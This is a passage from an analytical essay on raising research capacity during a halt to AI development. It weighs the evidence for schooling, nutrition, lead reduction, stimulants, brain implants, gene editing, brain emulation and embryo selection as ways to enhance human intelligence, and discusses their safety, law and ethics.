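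The largest part of the reserve of potential researchers is in poorer countries. China and India each have more people than the United States, Western Europe and Japan combined, and many of those people still lack the schooling or laboratories to do research. Jones can imagine the world's number of researchers growing by a factor of three or even seven as these countries develop. With λ/β at one third, knowledge would eventually be 44% or 91% higher. If half of that increase came within a century, it would add 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points to annual growth, roughly as much as he expects from population growth in the long run. Like removing barriers in rich countries, this doesn't depend on a halt, and some of it will happen anyway.

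### Size and speed

If a halt is limited in length, how quickly researchers arrive matters as much as how many do. An AI engineer could start in another field within months and do useful programming there almost immediately, but would need several years to lead research in it. Women who left science after their doctorates could return about as quickly if universities had posts for them. A ten-year-old who meets an inventor this year will probably not file a patent until the 2040s. India's universities could expand sooner, but new departments need professors, who take a decade or more to train.

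In the earlier example of a computing freeze, where computing makes up 5% of research input, the world would need about 8.5% more researchers from the first day, or some 850,000 people, to have as much knowledge after ten years as it would without the freeze. To keep up for thirty years, it would need about 29% more. Even if AI and chip companies released 100,000 people and all of them found posts in science, they would cover less than an eighth of the ten-year requirement. The rest would have to come from people with scientific training who work elsewhere, and governments would pay most of their salaries.

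## Raising the abilities of people already alive

A country that can't find enough new researchers could try to raise the abilities of the people it already has. The methods range from iodised salt to running a copy of a brain on a computer. They are hard to compare because a treatment can improve one kind of ability without changing the others.

Most studies report test scores. An intelligence test combines tasks such as defining words and completing patterns, and its makers scale the total so that the average IQ is 100 and about two thirds of people score between 85 and 115. People who do well on one task tend to do well on the others, so psychologists arrange abilities in a hierarchy, with narrow skills at the bottom and general intelligence at the top. *Students’ intelligence test results after six and sixteen months of irregular schooling* quotes the psychologist Linda Gottfredson, who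 describes intelligence as the ability to reason, plan and learn from experience, not as "test-taking smarts". Research output depends on knowledge, persistence, colleagues and equipment as well as intelligence.

A gain in one of these often fails to carry over to the next. In 2016, Melby-Lervåg, Redick and Hulme combined results from 87 publications on working-memory training, in which people practise holding items in mind. The trainees improved at the practised tasks and at similar ones, but not at reasoning or arithmetic. Average IQ scores rose by about three points a decade for much of the twentieth century, while research productivity fell. Harder problems may explain that fall, but it is still a reason not to assume that higher scores bring more discoveries.

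### Schooling

Schooling has the best evidence of any method. Able children tend to stay in school longer, so comparing graduates with dropouts gives only weak evidence that schooling raises intelligence. *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?* (2018), by Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob, combined only studies that accounted for this, covering more than 600,000 people. It found a gain of roughly 1 to 5 IQ points for each added year of school.

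The estimated gain from an extra year of education depends on the study design. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* gives average gains for three designs. Children born just before the cut-off date for school entry, who start a year earlier than children born just after it, gain 5.2 points. An extra year of basic schooling adds 2.1 points, and a year of higher education adds 1.2. The 2.1-point estimate relies on reforms such as Norway's, which raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine at different times in different districts. *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* describes a study of more than 100,000 Norwegian men, tested at 19 when they entered military service, that found a gain of 3.7 points per year of schooling.

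The estimate for higher education is the least certain. Those studies compare people who had the same score before university, but a single test measures ability imperfectly. If two teenagers both score 110 and only one goes on to university, that one was probably a little more able than the score suggested, and the resulting difference on a later test will be wrongly attributed to university. The estimated gain is smaller when a model allows for this. Genetic evidence supports an effect for schooling as a whole. *Education, intelligence and Alzheimer’s disease* uses inherited variants linked to longer schooling as a natural experiment and estimates a gain of about 2.4 points per year of schooling, although some of those variants may affect intelligence directly.

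The gains from education last into old age, but they may not be gains in general intelligence. Ritchie and his colleagues followed 1,091 Scots who took an intelligence test at 11 and ten further tests at 70. More education was associated with better results on particular skills, and the statistical model fitted best when none of the benefit came through general ability. *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span* also says that schooling mainly serves to train specific knowledge and skills, though these can help people reason by giving them better strategies. Such gains would still help science, because a chemist needs the specific skills anyway.

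Future scientists in rich countries already spend about twenty years in education, so more schooling would mostly help people who now leave early or never start. UNESCO counted about 270 million children and teenagers out of school in 2025.

### Iodine, food and lead

The largest gains on record come from ending deprivation. The thyroid gland needs iodine to make hormones that a growing brain depends on, and in the 1920s many Americans lived where soil and water contained little of it. Feyrer, Politi and Weil (2017) studied what happened after salt makers began adding iodine in 1924. The US Army was more likely to assign recruits with higher test scores to its air forces, and men from iodine-poor areas were more likely to be assigned there if they were born after the change. The economists had no individual test scores, so they used these assignments to estimate that iodine raised IQ by about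 15 points in the most deficient quarter of the population. Close to nine in ten people worldwide now use iodised salt, so the remaining potential gain is much smaller.

From 1969 to 1977, researchers in Guatemala gave young children in some villages a nutritious drink. Boys who had received it in their first two years earned 46% more per hour as men, but children who received it only after the age of three had no such gain. Higher wages don't prove higher intelligence, but the timing fits the findings on iodine deficiency, which does most of its harm before birth.

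Lead lowers IQ by poisoning the developing brain. Lanphear and colleagues (2005) pooled data on 1,333 children and found that IQ was 3.9 points lower at 10 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood than at 2.4. About half of that loss occurred by 5 micrograms, a level that up to 800 million children reach or exceed, according to a 2020 estimate by UNICEF and the charity Pure Earth. Treatment afterwards doesn't seem to help. In a trial of 780 children, a drug that removes lead from the blood reduced lead levels but didn't improve test scores. Governments therefore have to prevent children's exposure to lead from paint, pots, spices and battery recycling, and most of the benefit would go to infants and children not yet born.

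### Stimulants

Drugs are the only method that working scientists could start using tomorrow. Methylphenidate (sold as Ritalin) and amphetamine raise the activity of dopamine and noradrenaline, two chemical messengers that affect motivation and attention. Modafinil, a drug for sleep disorders, works partly in the same way.

In 2020, Roberts and colleagues combined the placebo-controlled trials in healthy adults. Methylphenidate improved performance by 0.21 standard deviations and modafinil by 0.12, while amphetamine had no reliable effect. Those gains would equal about three and two IQ points, but they were measured on short laboratory tasks and last only as long as the drug does. Methylphenidate helped most with recall and sustained attention. An earlier meta-analysis, cited in *Social Policy and Cognitive Enhancement*, found some benefit to memory and none to attention. The evidence therefore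 looks stronger for memory than for attention. *The impact of neuroscience on society* notes that the memory benefit appears mainly when people are tested after a delay, which suggests that the drugs help the brain store what it has learned.

Research is more like a puzzle with too many possible answers to check. In *Not so smart?* (2023), Bowman, Coghill and colleagues gave such a puzzle to 40 people aged 18 to 35. Each person had to choose the most valuable set of items that a knapsack could hold, given each item's weight and value. Everyone did this in four sessions at least a week apart, once on each of the three drugs and once on a placebo, without knowing which they had taken.

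The drugs made people try harder but do slightly worse. Methylphenidate added 29 seconds to the time they spent on each puzzle, and amphetamine added 19. They also moved more items in and out of the knapsack, but each move added less value. They found the best answer about as often as on the placebo, roughly half the time, and the average value of their selections fell a little. Bowman and colleagues attribute this to more haphazard searching, because even people's first full knapsack was further from the best one.

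The most productive participants, whose moves were better than average on the placebo, tended to fall below average on the drugs, which is worrying for science. Chance alone would pull high scorers back towards the average, but not past it. However, the experiment was small and used single doses at the high end of normal use, and people who take a drug regularly may respond differently.

Stimulants help more clearly when people are exhausted, though a scientist could get the same benefit from a night's sleep. *Vigilance Decrement and Enhancement Techniques* describes small studies in which pilots kept awake for 37 to 40 hours rated their own alertness higher on modafinil.

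### Stimulation and implants

The simplest form of brain stimulation passes a weak current between electrodes on the scalp, which makes the cells underneath slightly more or less likely to fire. A 2015 review by Horvath and colleagues found no reliable effect of a single session on any mental ability they examined. Repeated sessions look more effective. Grover and colleagues (2022) gave 150 people aged 65 to 88 an alternating current for 20 minutes on four days in a row, and their recall of word lists was still better a month later. In a 2025 experiment led by Roi Cohen Kadosh with 72 adults, stimulation helped people learn calculations if the links between two relevant brain regions were initially weak. Both results suggest that stimulation helps people with some deficit, which few leading researchers have.

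Brain–computer interfaces read signals from electrodes inside the skull. A program learns which patterns of activity go with an intended movement, then moves a cursor accordingly. The best-known implant, Neuralink's, has 1,024 electrodes on 64 flexible threads, which a robot inserts into the brain. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes its first three users, all paralysed, who had used it for more than 4,900 hours in total. One of them controlled a cursor at 8 bits a second, though some threads slipped out of place in one participant. By January 2026, Neuralink had 21 people in its trials. Other teams decode speech. In 2025, Kunz and colleagues turned sentences that paralysed people only imagined saying into text, with up to 74% accuracy.

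The implant is a huge gain for a paralysed person, but a healthy scientist would get almost nothing from it. In a 2025 article, Zheng and Meister calculate that people act at about 10 bits a second, whether they are typing or playing a fast video game, although their senses take in vastly more. If they are right, the implant already comes close to what working hands can do, and the speed of thought would still limit a faster connection.

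*Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes a similar point about getting information into the brain. Screens already do this quickly. To do better, an implant would have to write knowledge directly into a person's memories and skills, and neuroscientists don't know how the brain stores these. Yudkowsky and Soares still favour enhancement, but not as a substitute for a halt.

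### Editing genes in adult brains

*Significantly Enhancing Adult Intelligence With Gene Editing May Be Possible*, published in 2023 under the pseudonym GeneSmith, is the most ambitious biological proposal for adults. It starts from an estimate that 10,000 to 24,000 genetic variants affect intelligence, each by about 0.2 IQ points. A doctor would inject tiny fat bubbles, like those in some COVID vaccines, that carry instructions for a gene editor. Brain cells would absorb the bubbles and build the editor, which would change hundreds of variants to the versions associated with higher IQ scores. Newer editors can make these changes without cutting both strands of DNA, which makes them much safer than the original CRISPR method.

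With present knowledge, GeneSmith's own assumptions imply a modest gain of about 6 IQ points in an adult. On those assumptions, a perfect set of edits in an embryo would add about 30 points. For an adult, he assumes that half of the edits would succeed in a typical cell and that half of each variant's effect would survive, because some genes matter only while the brain is growing. Smaller losses for errors and unreachable variants reduce the adult gain to 21% of the embryo figure. His headline figure of more than 100 points would require 2,500 edits, and genetic and test data from three million people to show which variants to change. The predictors he used are based on data from about 135,000 people.

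Even 6 points is optimistic, partly because editors are hard to deliver. The brain has roughly 200 billion cells, and the best virus for delivering editors reaches 5% to 20% of them. Viruses also provoke an immune response that makes a second dose difficult. If editors reached 20% of cells and worked perfectly there, the same calculation would give 2.5 points.

The number of edits is another obstacle. The records GeneSmith cites are 31 different edits at once with one type of editor and three with the more versatile type, both in laboratory cells that are unusually easy to edit. At 31 per treatment, 2,500 edits would take about 80 treatments, and each would add to the risk of damaging the wrong gene.

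The hardest objection is that an adult brain has already grown. One gene that helps young neurons find their place is about 80 times less active at age 27 than before birth, so changing it later would do little. Other genes, including many that affect the connections between neurons, stay active for life. Nobody knows how much of the effect on intelligence comes from each group. In the online discussion *Significantly enhancing adult intelligence with gene editing*, a sceptic guesses that only 1% to 20% of the effect remains in adulthood, which would cut the 6 points to 2.5 at most. A laboratory manager who works on cell therapy thinks that just proving the idea in mice could take 10 to 20 years. GeneSmith has since started a company, which was working with cell cultures when he last reported on it in the discussion.

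### Running a brain as software

Whole brain emulation would copy a person instead of improving one. If it worked, it could produce a thousand copies of a brilliant physicist. Technicians would preserve a brain after death, slice it, image every slice and trace each neuron and connection. A computer would then run a model of that network. The model would have to reproduce the brain's inner workings, not just imitate the person's behaviour as a chatbot trained on a diary might.

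A computing freeze would remove that prospect even if the scanning succeeded. Processing speed alone looks manageable, since *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) puts the brain's computation at 10^15 to 10^17 operations a second and ten H100 chips can perform 10^16. But Zanichelli and colleagues identify memory and the links between chips as the main limits. They estimate that each mouse neuron needs 15 to 30 kilobytes. At that rate, the 86 billion neurons of a human brain need 1.3 to 2.6 million gigabytes, which would fill 4,500 to 9,000 of Nvidia's 288-gigabyte chips. A million such chips would have enough memory for 110 to 220 human brains, compared with almost 10 million researchers in the world.

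A recent simulation supports the estimate. In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) simulated 86 billion simplified neurons and 100 trillion connections on a Chinese supercomputer, which required at least 2.7 million gigabytes of memory. They can save memory by regenerating connections from a formula as needed, but only because the connections are random and never change. A real person's connections hold that person's memories, so the computer would have to store every connection. Speed is also a problem. An earlier simulation of the same number of neurons, on 14,012 graphics chips, ran 65 to 119 times slower than real time. At that pace, an emulated scientist would take three to six weeks to do eight hours of work.

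Brain emulation could add a noticeable number of researchers only if computing kept growing, though better programs would help. Even a milder halt might forbid emulation, because software that thinks like a person and can be copied at will is close to what the halt is meant to prevent.

None of the simulations at human scale copies an actual brain. Feng and colleagues inferred the wiring from medical scans that can't show single neurons, and their model can't learn. The largest piece of human brain imaged in enough detail is about one cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the whole. It contains about 16,000 cells, and experts had fully checked only 104 of them when Zanichelli and colleagues wrote. Checking a difficult mouse neuron costs about $400. At that rate, checking 86 billion neurons would cost $34 trillion, though most human neurons are simpler. A new AI system reportedly makes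 the checking 84 times faster, so progress here depends on the kind of narrow scientific AI that the draft by Scher and colleagues would encourage.

Work on insects is much further along. Researchers have mapped the whole brain of an adult fruit fly, about 140,000 neurons. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, the company Eon Systems has connected a model of this brain to a simulated body, which then produced several behaviours, and plans to do the same for a mouse within two years. The Verge responded with the headline "No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer". In October 2026, *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* reported behaviour from an untrained model based on a fly wiring diagram that includes the nerve cord. A wiring diagram evidently holds much of the information needed to reproduce a fly's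 behaviour. But it lacks most of the chemistry that determines how strongly neurons affect one another, and nobody can record enough living neurons in people to supply the missing information.

Forecasts put human brain emulation decades away. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) puts a working model of the human brain twenty years away. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a chance of about 50% that human brain emulation will be achieved by 2064. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone mapping the complete male fruit fly brain* says only that modelling the human brain "remains out of reach".

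### What could matter within twenty years

| Method | Likely gain | Who would benefit | Readiness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More schooling | 1–5 IQ points per year, perhaps in specific skills only | Young people who would otherwise leave school | In use |
| Iodine | Up to about 15 points after severe deficiency | Children of the remaining iodine-poor mothers | In use |
| Less lead | About 2 points at 5 micrograms per decilitre, 4 at 10 | Infants and future children in polluted places | In use, far from complete |
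| Stimulants | 0.1–0.2 standard deviations on simple tasks, none on a hard puzzle | Mainly tired people | On prescription |
| Brain stimulation | Better recall for a month in older people | People with a weakness to correct | Experimental |
| Brain–computer interfaces | Restored speech and computer use | Paralysed people | Small human trials |
| Adult gene editing | None shown; 0–6 points on present data | Nobody yet | Cell cultures |
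| Brain emulation | Unknown | Nobody yet | Disputed models of flies |

Of the schooling, iodine and lead programmes, only schooling is likely to add many researchers by the mid-2040s. A twelve-year-old in India or Nigeria who stays in school because of a programme starting now could be publishing research by the early 2040s. A young child protected from lead now would only just be starting university by then, so the iodine and lead programmes matter more if the halt lasts two generations. All three help more people become able to do science, but do little for those who already can.

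No method available today raises the abilities of established scientists by much. Gene editing in adults is the most likely to change that, and a halt of several decades would allow time to develop it, but its supporters have not yet shown an effect on intelligence even in mice.

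## Selecting and editing embryos for higher intelligence

Changing genes before birth avoids the main problem with changing them in adults, because the brain has not yet grown. In vitro fertilisation (IVF) already gives many parents a choice of embryos. Doctors collect eggs, fertilise them in a dish and usually transfer one embryo at a time to the womb. Clinics have long tested embryos for single-gene diseases and for missing or extra chromosomes, and since 2025 companies have openly sold predictions of intelligence. A child born from a selected or edited embryo would need about 25 years to become a scientist, so these methods matter only if a halt is long.

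### How a polygenic score works

Researchers use genome-wide association studies to look for the thousands of common variants that each affect intelligence slightly. They collect DNA and test results from hundreds of thousands of people and check, at millions of places in the genome, whether people with one version of the DNA do slightly better on the tests than people with another. To calculate a person's polygenic score, they multiply the number of copies the person has of each variant's favourable version (zero, one or two) by the variant's estimated effect, then add up the results for all variants.

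Genetic variants with small individual effects can together usefully predict a trait. *Heritable polygenic editing* (Visscher, Gyngell and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of height. A typical variant changes height by a millimetre or less, but a score built from about 12,000 variants has a standard deviation of around 4 cm.

R² measures a score's accuracy as the share of a trait's variation that the score accounts for. Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019), in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, used data from about 235,000 people to build a score for intelligence, which had an R² of 4.3% among young Greek men. Larger samples can make scores more accurate. For years of education, R² rose from 3.2% to 11% when the sample grew from 300,000 to 1.1 million people. But a score can't capture variants that the study behind it doesn't measure, and one family study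 attributed more than half of the variation in cognitive ability to rare variants that most studies miss.

Embryos from one couple are siblings, and polygenic scores predict differences between siblings less well than differences between strangers. Some variants are more common in families or regions with better schools, so the scores include some of the schools' effect. Parents' genes also affect the home they provide, even through variants the child doesn't inherit. Siblings share their parents and usually their schools, so these effects don't help predict which sibling will do better.

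Ancestry matters because most variants in a score are only markers that people tend to inherit along with the variant that has the effect. These patterns differ between populations, and most large studies have used people of European descent. The company Herasight reports that its intelligence score keeps about two thirds of its effect among African Americans, so they would gain about a third less from selection.

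### The gain from choosing among embryos

IQ has a standard deviation of 15, so predicted IQ with accuracy R² has a variance of 15² · R² across the population. Half of this variance comes from differences between couples' averages. The other half comes from the random mix of genes each child inherits, and parents can select only on that half. The standard deviation of predicted IQ among one couple's embryos is therefore 15 · √(R²/2).

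Let i(n) be the expected value of the largest of n random draws from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. If parents choose the embryo with the highest score, the expected gain over a random embryo is

gain = i(n) · 15 · √(R²/2)

For R² = 0.10 and ten embryos, i(n) is 1.54 and the standard deviation among the embryos is 3.35 points, so the gain is 5.2 points.

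This estimate is too high for two reasons. First, a given difference in score predicts a smaller IQ difference between siblings than between strangers. If it is only 80% as large, for example, the gain falls to 4.1 points. Second, some embryos fail to implant or are miscarried. If half of all transfers lead to a birth and the parents transfer the highest-scoring embryos first, the child will often come from the second or third embryo. That multiplies the gain from ten embryos by 0.73, leaving 3.0 points.

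| Embryos | i(n) | Gain from the formula | After both corrections |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.9 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 3.9 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 5.2 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 8.4 | 6.0 |

A typical IVF cycle produces about five viable embryos. Karavani and colleagues add that 35% of embryos have the wrong number of chromosomes when the mother is 35, and 60% when she is 40. A couple with ten embryos may therefore have only four to choose from if the mother is 40. Couples can go through several cycles, but each one is expensive and uncomfortable for the woman.

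### Why published estimates differ

Shulman and Bostrom (2014) made the idea widely known in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*. They simulated ten million couples and found a gain of 11.5 points from choosing the best of ten embryos, according to *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), which reprints their results. They took the standard deviation among a couple's embryos to be 7.5 points, which means an R² of 50% in the formula above and in effect assumes that geneticists had already found nearly everything there was to find about the genetics of intelligence.

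Karavani and colleagues paired the genomes of living adults at random, simulated the embryos each couple might have and predicted the embryos' IQs with a real polygenic score. The average gain was about 3 points when choosing from ten embryos and 2.5 when choosing from five. The two studies use the same mathematics, and their results differ almost entirely because of their values of R². *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, an online analysis based on data from 2016 and 2017, falls in between. It assumes that common variants could explain at most 33% of the variation in intelligence and gets an upper limit of 9 points.

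The Infinitesimal's *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, a blog post on statistical genetics, gives a lower maximum for the gain from selection. A large study of siblings suggested that common variants account for at most 14% of the variation in IQ once family background is removed. Selecting from ten embryos would then yield about 6 points, even if a genetic score captured all of that variation. For comparison, a person's IQ score typically differs by 8 points when they retake the test a month later.

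Individual results would also vary widely around the average gain. If R² is 15% and the parents are average, Karavani and colleagues calculate that the highest-scoring of ten embryos would have an expected IQ of 106, with a 95% chance of being between 88 and 125 and about a one in four chance of being below 100. They also tested selection on the heights of grown children in 28 large families. The child with the highest genetic score was the tallest in only seven families, and was shorter than the family's average in five.

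### What companies offer

In June 2025, Nucleus Genomics announced a service costing about $6,000 that includes IQ predictions for embryos. Herasight followed a month later with a more expensive one. Herasight has also developed a way to calculate scores from the chromosome tests that clinics already do, and says parents therefore no longer need "expensive and specialized wet-lab procedures". Another company, Orchid, screens embryos for risk of conditions such as schizophrenia and Alzheimer's disease.

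Herasight's claims for intelligence are the most detailed. Kirkegaard's *a new polygenic score for intelligence*, an enthusiastic report on the company's validation study, says Herasight's score explains 16% of the variation in cognitive ability in the UK Biobank, a large British health study. By the formula, this gives a gain of 6.5 points from ten embryos. Herasight argues that the true figure is higher, because the Biobank's short tests measure intelligence poorly and so make any score look less predictive than it is. After correcting for this, the company puts the association within families at about 0.45, which would mean a gain of about 7 points.

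These figures are fairly close to the Infinitesimal's limit of 6, which may also be too low if the tests behind it were unreliable. The main dispute is over how far to trust the scores. Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* explains that early scores mixed up genetic effects with the advantages of well-off families, so companies have to validate theirs on siblings. Herasight has done this, but it treats its scoring method as part of a commercial product, which makes independent checks harder. Nobody has checked any of these predictions on children who were selected for intelligence. Aurea, the first child born after polygenic screening of any kind, is only about six.

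The Infinitesimal gives another reason for doubt. In a 2022 analysis of the UK Biobank, the variants' effects in a person had a correlation of −0.59 with the effects associated with the same variants in the person's parents. Taken literally, this means that genes that raise a child's intelligence would lower it when only the parents carry them, which hardly anyone believes. More likely, the studies contain some distortion that geneticists don't yet understand, and scores built from them may contain it too.

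Companies can also make a small change look large by reporting it as a reduction in risk. In the Infinitesimal's simulation, choosing from ten embryos lowered body mass index by about one point, yet it nearly halved the share of children above a cut-off of 40. Many of the children who were no longer above the cut-off had moved only from 41 to 40 and would have almost the same health problems. The same would apply to a claim that selection halves the chance of a very low IQ.

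Professional societies have warned that polygenic screening isn't ready for clinics even for disease, according to *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care*, a review from May 2026. In September 2026, *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening in best-prognosis preimplantation genetic testing* compared embryos chosen by a breast-cancer score with embryos chosen by ordinary quality grades, and found that they typically differed by only 10 to 12 points in score ranking. The study argues against using the scores alone in routine care.

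### Eggs from other cells and repeated selection

The number of eggs limits the number of embryos, so some researchers are trying to make eggs from other cells. In 2016, a Japanese team turned mouse stem cells, some made from the tail of an adult, into eggs that produced fertile pups, though most of the embryos died. By 2018, the same approach had produced only early precursors of eggs from human cells. In September 2025, a team at Oregon Health & Science University used a different method, putting the nuclei of human skin cells into donated eggs. The team made 82 such eggs, and about 9% grew into six-day-old embryos after fertilisation. These embryos had abnormal chromosomes.

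More embryos alone would not help much. At an R² of 0.10, the formula gives 8.4 points for a hundred embryos and 10.9 for a thousand. *How to Make Superbabies*, which favours stronger methods, also calculates that the gains flatten beyond about 40 embryos.

Laboratory-made eggs and sperm would matter much more if they allowed iterated embryo selection. Technicians would select the best of a group of embryos, turn their cells into eggs and sperm, combine these to make new embryos and select again. *Choose the best of your virtual children* quotes Shulman and Bostrom as expecting each round of egg and sperm production to take six months or less. Ten rounds would take about five years, compared with about 250 years for ten ordinary human generations.

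Shulman and Bostrom estimated that five rounds of choosing one embryo in ten would add at most 65 IQ points, again assuming a nearly perfect genetic score. At an R² of 0.10, the first round adds 5.2 points, so five would add 26 at best. Later rounds would add less because selection uses up genetic variation, and because each new mix of genes weakens the link between the markers in the score and the variants that affect intelligence. Cattle breeders can correct their genetic scores by continuing to measure new animals. Embryos can't be tested for intelligence, so after ten rounds nobody would know whether the score still predicted it until the children were at school.

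No one appears to have completed several rounds of selection this way, even in mice. Human cells would also collect mutations during years in the laboratory. Avoiding inbreeding would require many donors, so the parents who raised the child might have contributed only a small part of its genome. Forecasters cited in EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection* expect the first birth from a laboratory-made egg or sperm cell in the mid-2030s, and repeated selection would have to come later.

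### Choosing single chromosomes

Selecting individual chromosomes would allow a larger gain from one couple's genes than selecting among their embryos. Each parent has two copies of each of the 22 ordinary chromosomes and passes on one of each, usually after the copies have exchanged some segments. Ignoring these exchanges and the sex chromosomes, a couple can have 2^44, or about 18 trillion, different embryos. The best one has the better copy of every chromosome from both parents. No couple could find it by making embryos at random, but a laboratory that could pick individual chromosomes might build it.

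The gain formula also applies to choosing chromosomes. Choosing the better of two copies gains 0.56 standard deviations of that chromosome's contribution, and the laboratory makes 44 such choices. If the chromosomes contributed equally, the total would be 0.56 · √44 · 15 · √R², or nearly 18 points at an R² of 0.10. Chromosomes differ in length, which lowers the total to about 17 points, more than three times the gain from choosing the best of ten embryos with the same score. Correcting for accuracy within families, at 80%, reduces the gain to 14 points.

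Biologists have moved single chromosomes between cells since the 1970s, and in 2005 a team in London produced mice that carried most of human chromosome 21. Replacing dozens of chromosomes in one human cell without damage is far beyond this. The cell would also need the right chemical marks on its DNA. Eggs and sperm mark some genes differently, and an embryo with the wrong marks may die or develop a serious disorder.

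### Editing many variants at once

Editing could give embryos genes that neither parent carries, which selection cannot do. In 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genomes he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. The editing changed only one gene and introduced errors, and he went to prison for it.

Visscher and colleagues modelled what might happen if doctors could edit many variants safely, which they think may become possible in about 30 years. Their main examples are diseases. For each, they took the known variants with the strongest expected effect, assumed that these variants cause the disease, and calculated the lifetime risk of a person with ten of them edited.

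| Disease | Risk without editing | Risk after ten edits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alzheimer's disease | 5% | Under 0.6% |
| Schizophrenia | 1% | 0.1% |
| Type 2 diabetes | 10% | 0.2% |
| Coronary artery disease | 6% | 0.1% |
| Major depression | 15% | 9% |

The largest reductions for heart disease and diabetes depend on rare, strongly protective variants. Depression is probably a better guide to what editing could do for intelligence, because each known common variant has only a small effect on either trait. An analysis of *embryo editing* based on 2015 data put the largest single effect on intelligence at about half an IQ point, and early estimates of the largest effects tend to be too high. If a typical edit adds 0.2 points, the average in GeneSmith's proposal for adults, about 26 successful edits would match the gain the formula gives for selecting the best of ten embryos. A very large gain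 would take a few hundred.

Scientists have made dozens of edits in a single animal genome. The American company eGenesis has produced pigs with 69 edits to provide kidneys for people, and a man in Massachusetts received one of these kidneys in 2024. But 59 of the edits disabled copies of the same viral sequence, so one molecular guide could find them all. The scientists also edited cells first, picked out those with the right changes and cloned pigs from them. Editing for intelligence would need a different guide for each variant, and cloning a person from edited cells would be illegal in many countries.

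Results in human embryos are much less encouraging. In 2020, a team at Columbia University tried to repair a gene that causes blindness and found that cutting the DNA often made the embryo lose part or all of the chromosome. Newer editing tools avoid such cuts but still introduce errors. Even Jonathan Anomaly of Herasight, whose company would gain from public interest in the field, said in SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease* that editing many variants at once "may be quite a few years away".

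Geneticists also rarely know which variant to change. A marker is good enough for choosing an embryo because the embryo usually inherits the causal variant along with it, but editing the marker would not help and could do harm. In the heart disease model, ten edits cut the predicted risk 32-fold, but only 9.5-fold if the two strongest variants turn out to be markers.

Nature published a critical reply alongside the model. *Human embryo editing against disease is unsafe and unproven* (2025) argues that the risks are considerable and the benefits uncertain. Visscher and colleagues concede most of the technical points and describe their calculation as a way to start the ethical debate early. Nature's editorial *We need to talk about human genome editing* (2025) likewise urged societies to use the coming decades to prepare. The model offers little support for forecasts about intelligence, because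 it assumes that several unsolved problems have been solved and none of its calculations covers intelligence.

### Safety

Selection among ten embryos is the safest of these methods, since the parents could have conceived any of the embryos anyway. It can still raise the risk of autism and anorexia, because the variants associated with higher intelligence tend to go with a higher risk of both, though with a lower risk of most psychiatric disorders. Parents could also select against autism and anorexia, but they would gain less in intelligence. Karavani and colleagues show that selecting equally for several unrelated traits divides the gain in each by the square root of the number of traits. With four traits, the gain from ten embryos falls from 5.2 points to 2.6.

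Editing also risks changing DNA in the wrong place. In a model by Visscher and colleagues, such errors substantially reduced health and fertility if each edit had at least a 20% chance of causing one and each error did more than very slight harm. With hundreds of edits, even a low error rate per edit would leave most embryos with at least one error. Testing a few cells before transfer can't rule out errors, because the remaining cells may differ.

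The stronger methods also rely on extrapolation. Association studies estimate each variant's effect from people who mostly have IQs between 70 and 130. Adding up hundreds of these effects could give a predicted IQ of 200, but no one with such a genome exists to check the prediction against. Effects add up fairly well within the normal range. Breeders have pushed farm animals far beyond their ancestors, but they have also bred broiler chickens and dairy cattle with serious health problems. Evolution may have kept some traits near a middle value for a reason, so a large push in one direction could reduce health or make the embryo unviable.

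Visscher and colleagues suggest limiting edits to combinations that already occur in living people. They estimate that about one person in two billion carries ten protective variants against Alzheimer's disease, so a few such people may be alive. Under the same rule, the target for intelligence would be the level of the most intelligent people now living. They also propose a sequence of steps that could itself take decades. They would start with monkeys, move on to children who would otherwise die young of a single-gene disease, and add more variants only after long follow-up.

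### What the law allows

In 2019, much of Europe allowed embryo testing only for a high risk of serious disease, and Britain's regulator kept a list of permitted conditions. China and Israel did not permit selection for traits such as intelligence. Karavani and colleagues, who reviewed these rules, found that the United States did not regulate the purpose of embryo testing. Companies there now sell IQ predictions openly. In *Precautions for polygenic embryo selection*, Ishii (2026) recommends that governments consider prohibiting polygenic selection, with a possible later exception for serious diseases that appear late in life.

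The rules for editing are much stricter. Biopolitical Times' *Briefly Noted*, a hostile response to Visscher and colleagues' model, says that scores of countries and an international treaty prohibit heritable editing. In 2021 China made it a crime to implant an edited embryo, and since 2015 the US Congress has barred the drug regulator from considering applications for trials. Governments that wanted enhanced scientists during a halt would have to repeal many of these laws.

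In surveys cited on the EA Forum, 13% to 28% of people approved of testing embryos for intelligence. Approval of IVF was similar before the first IVF baby was born in 1978, then rose sharply. In a 2020 survey, 64% of people in India favoured editing babies' genes for intelligence, far more than in any other country surveyed. Visscher and colleagues warn that countries may feel pressure to allow it if they fear falling behind one that does.

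### Consent, inequality and eugenics

An embryo can't consent to having its genes chosen, but nobody consents to their genes or their upbringing, and parents make many irreversible decisions for their children. A selected child would also find it hard to claim that selection harmed them, because without it a different child would have been born. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. This argument is weaker for editing, which could damage an embryo that would have grown into a healthy child, and which passes any mistakes on to later generations. Editing the genes of consenting adults would avoid the consent problem, if it worked.

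Rich parents would probably use these methods first. In Visscher and colleagues' disease model, editing makes risk more unequal until over half of the population has edited genomes. They propose public funding that gives priority to the worst off. Supporters of enhancement for science could add that everyone benefits from discoveries such as vaccines and theorems, whoever makes them. But enhanced children would also compete with everyone else for university places and well-paid jobs, and those benefits are shared much less widely.

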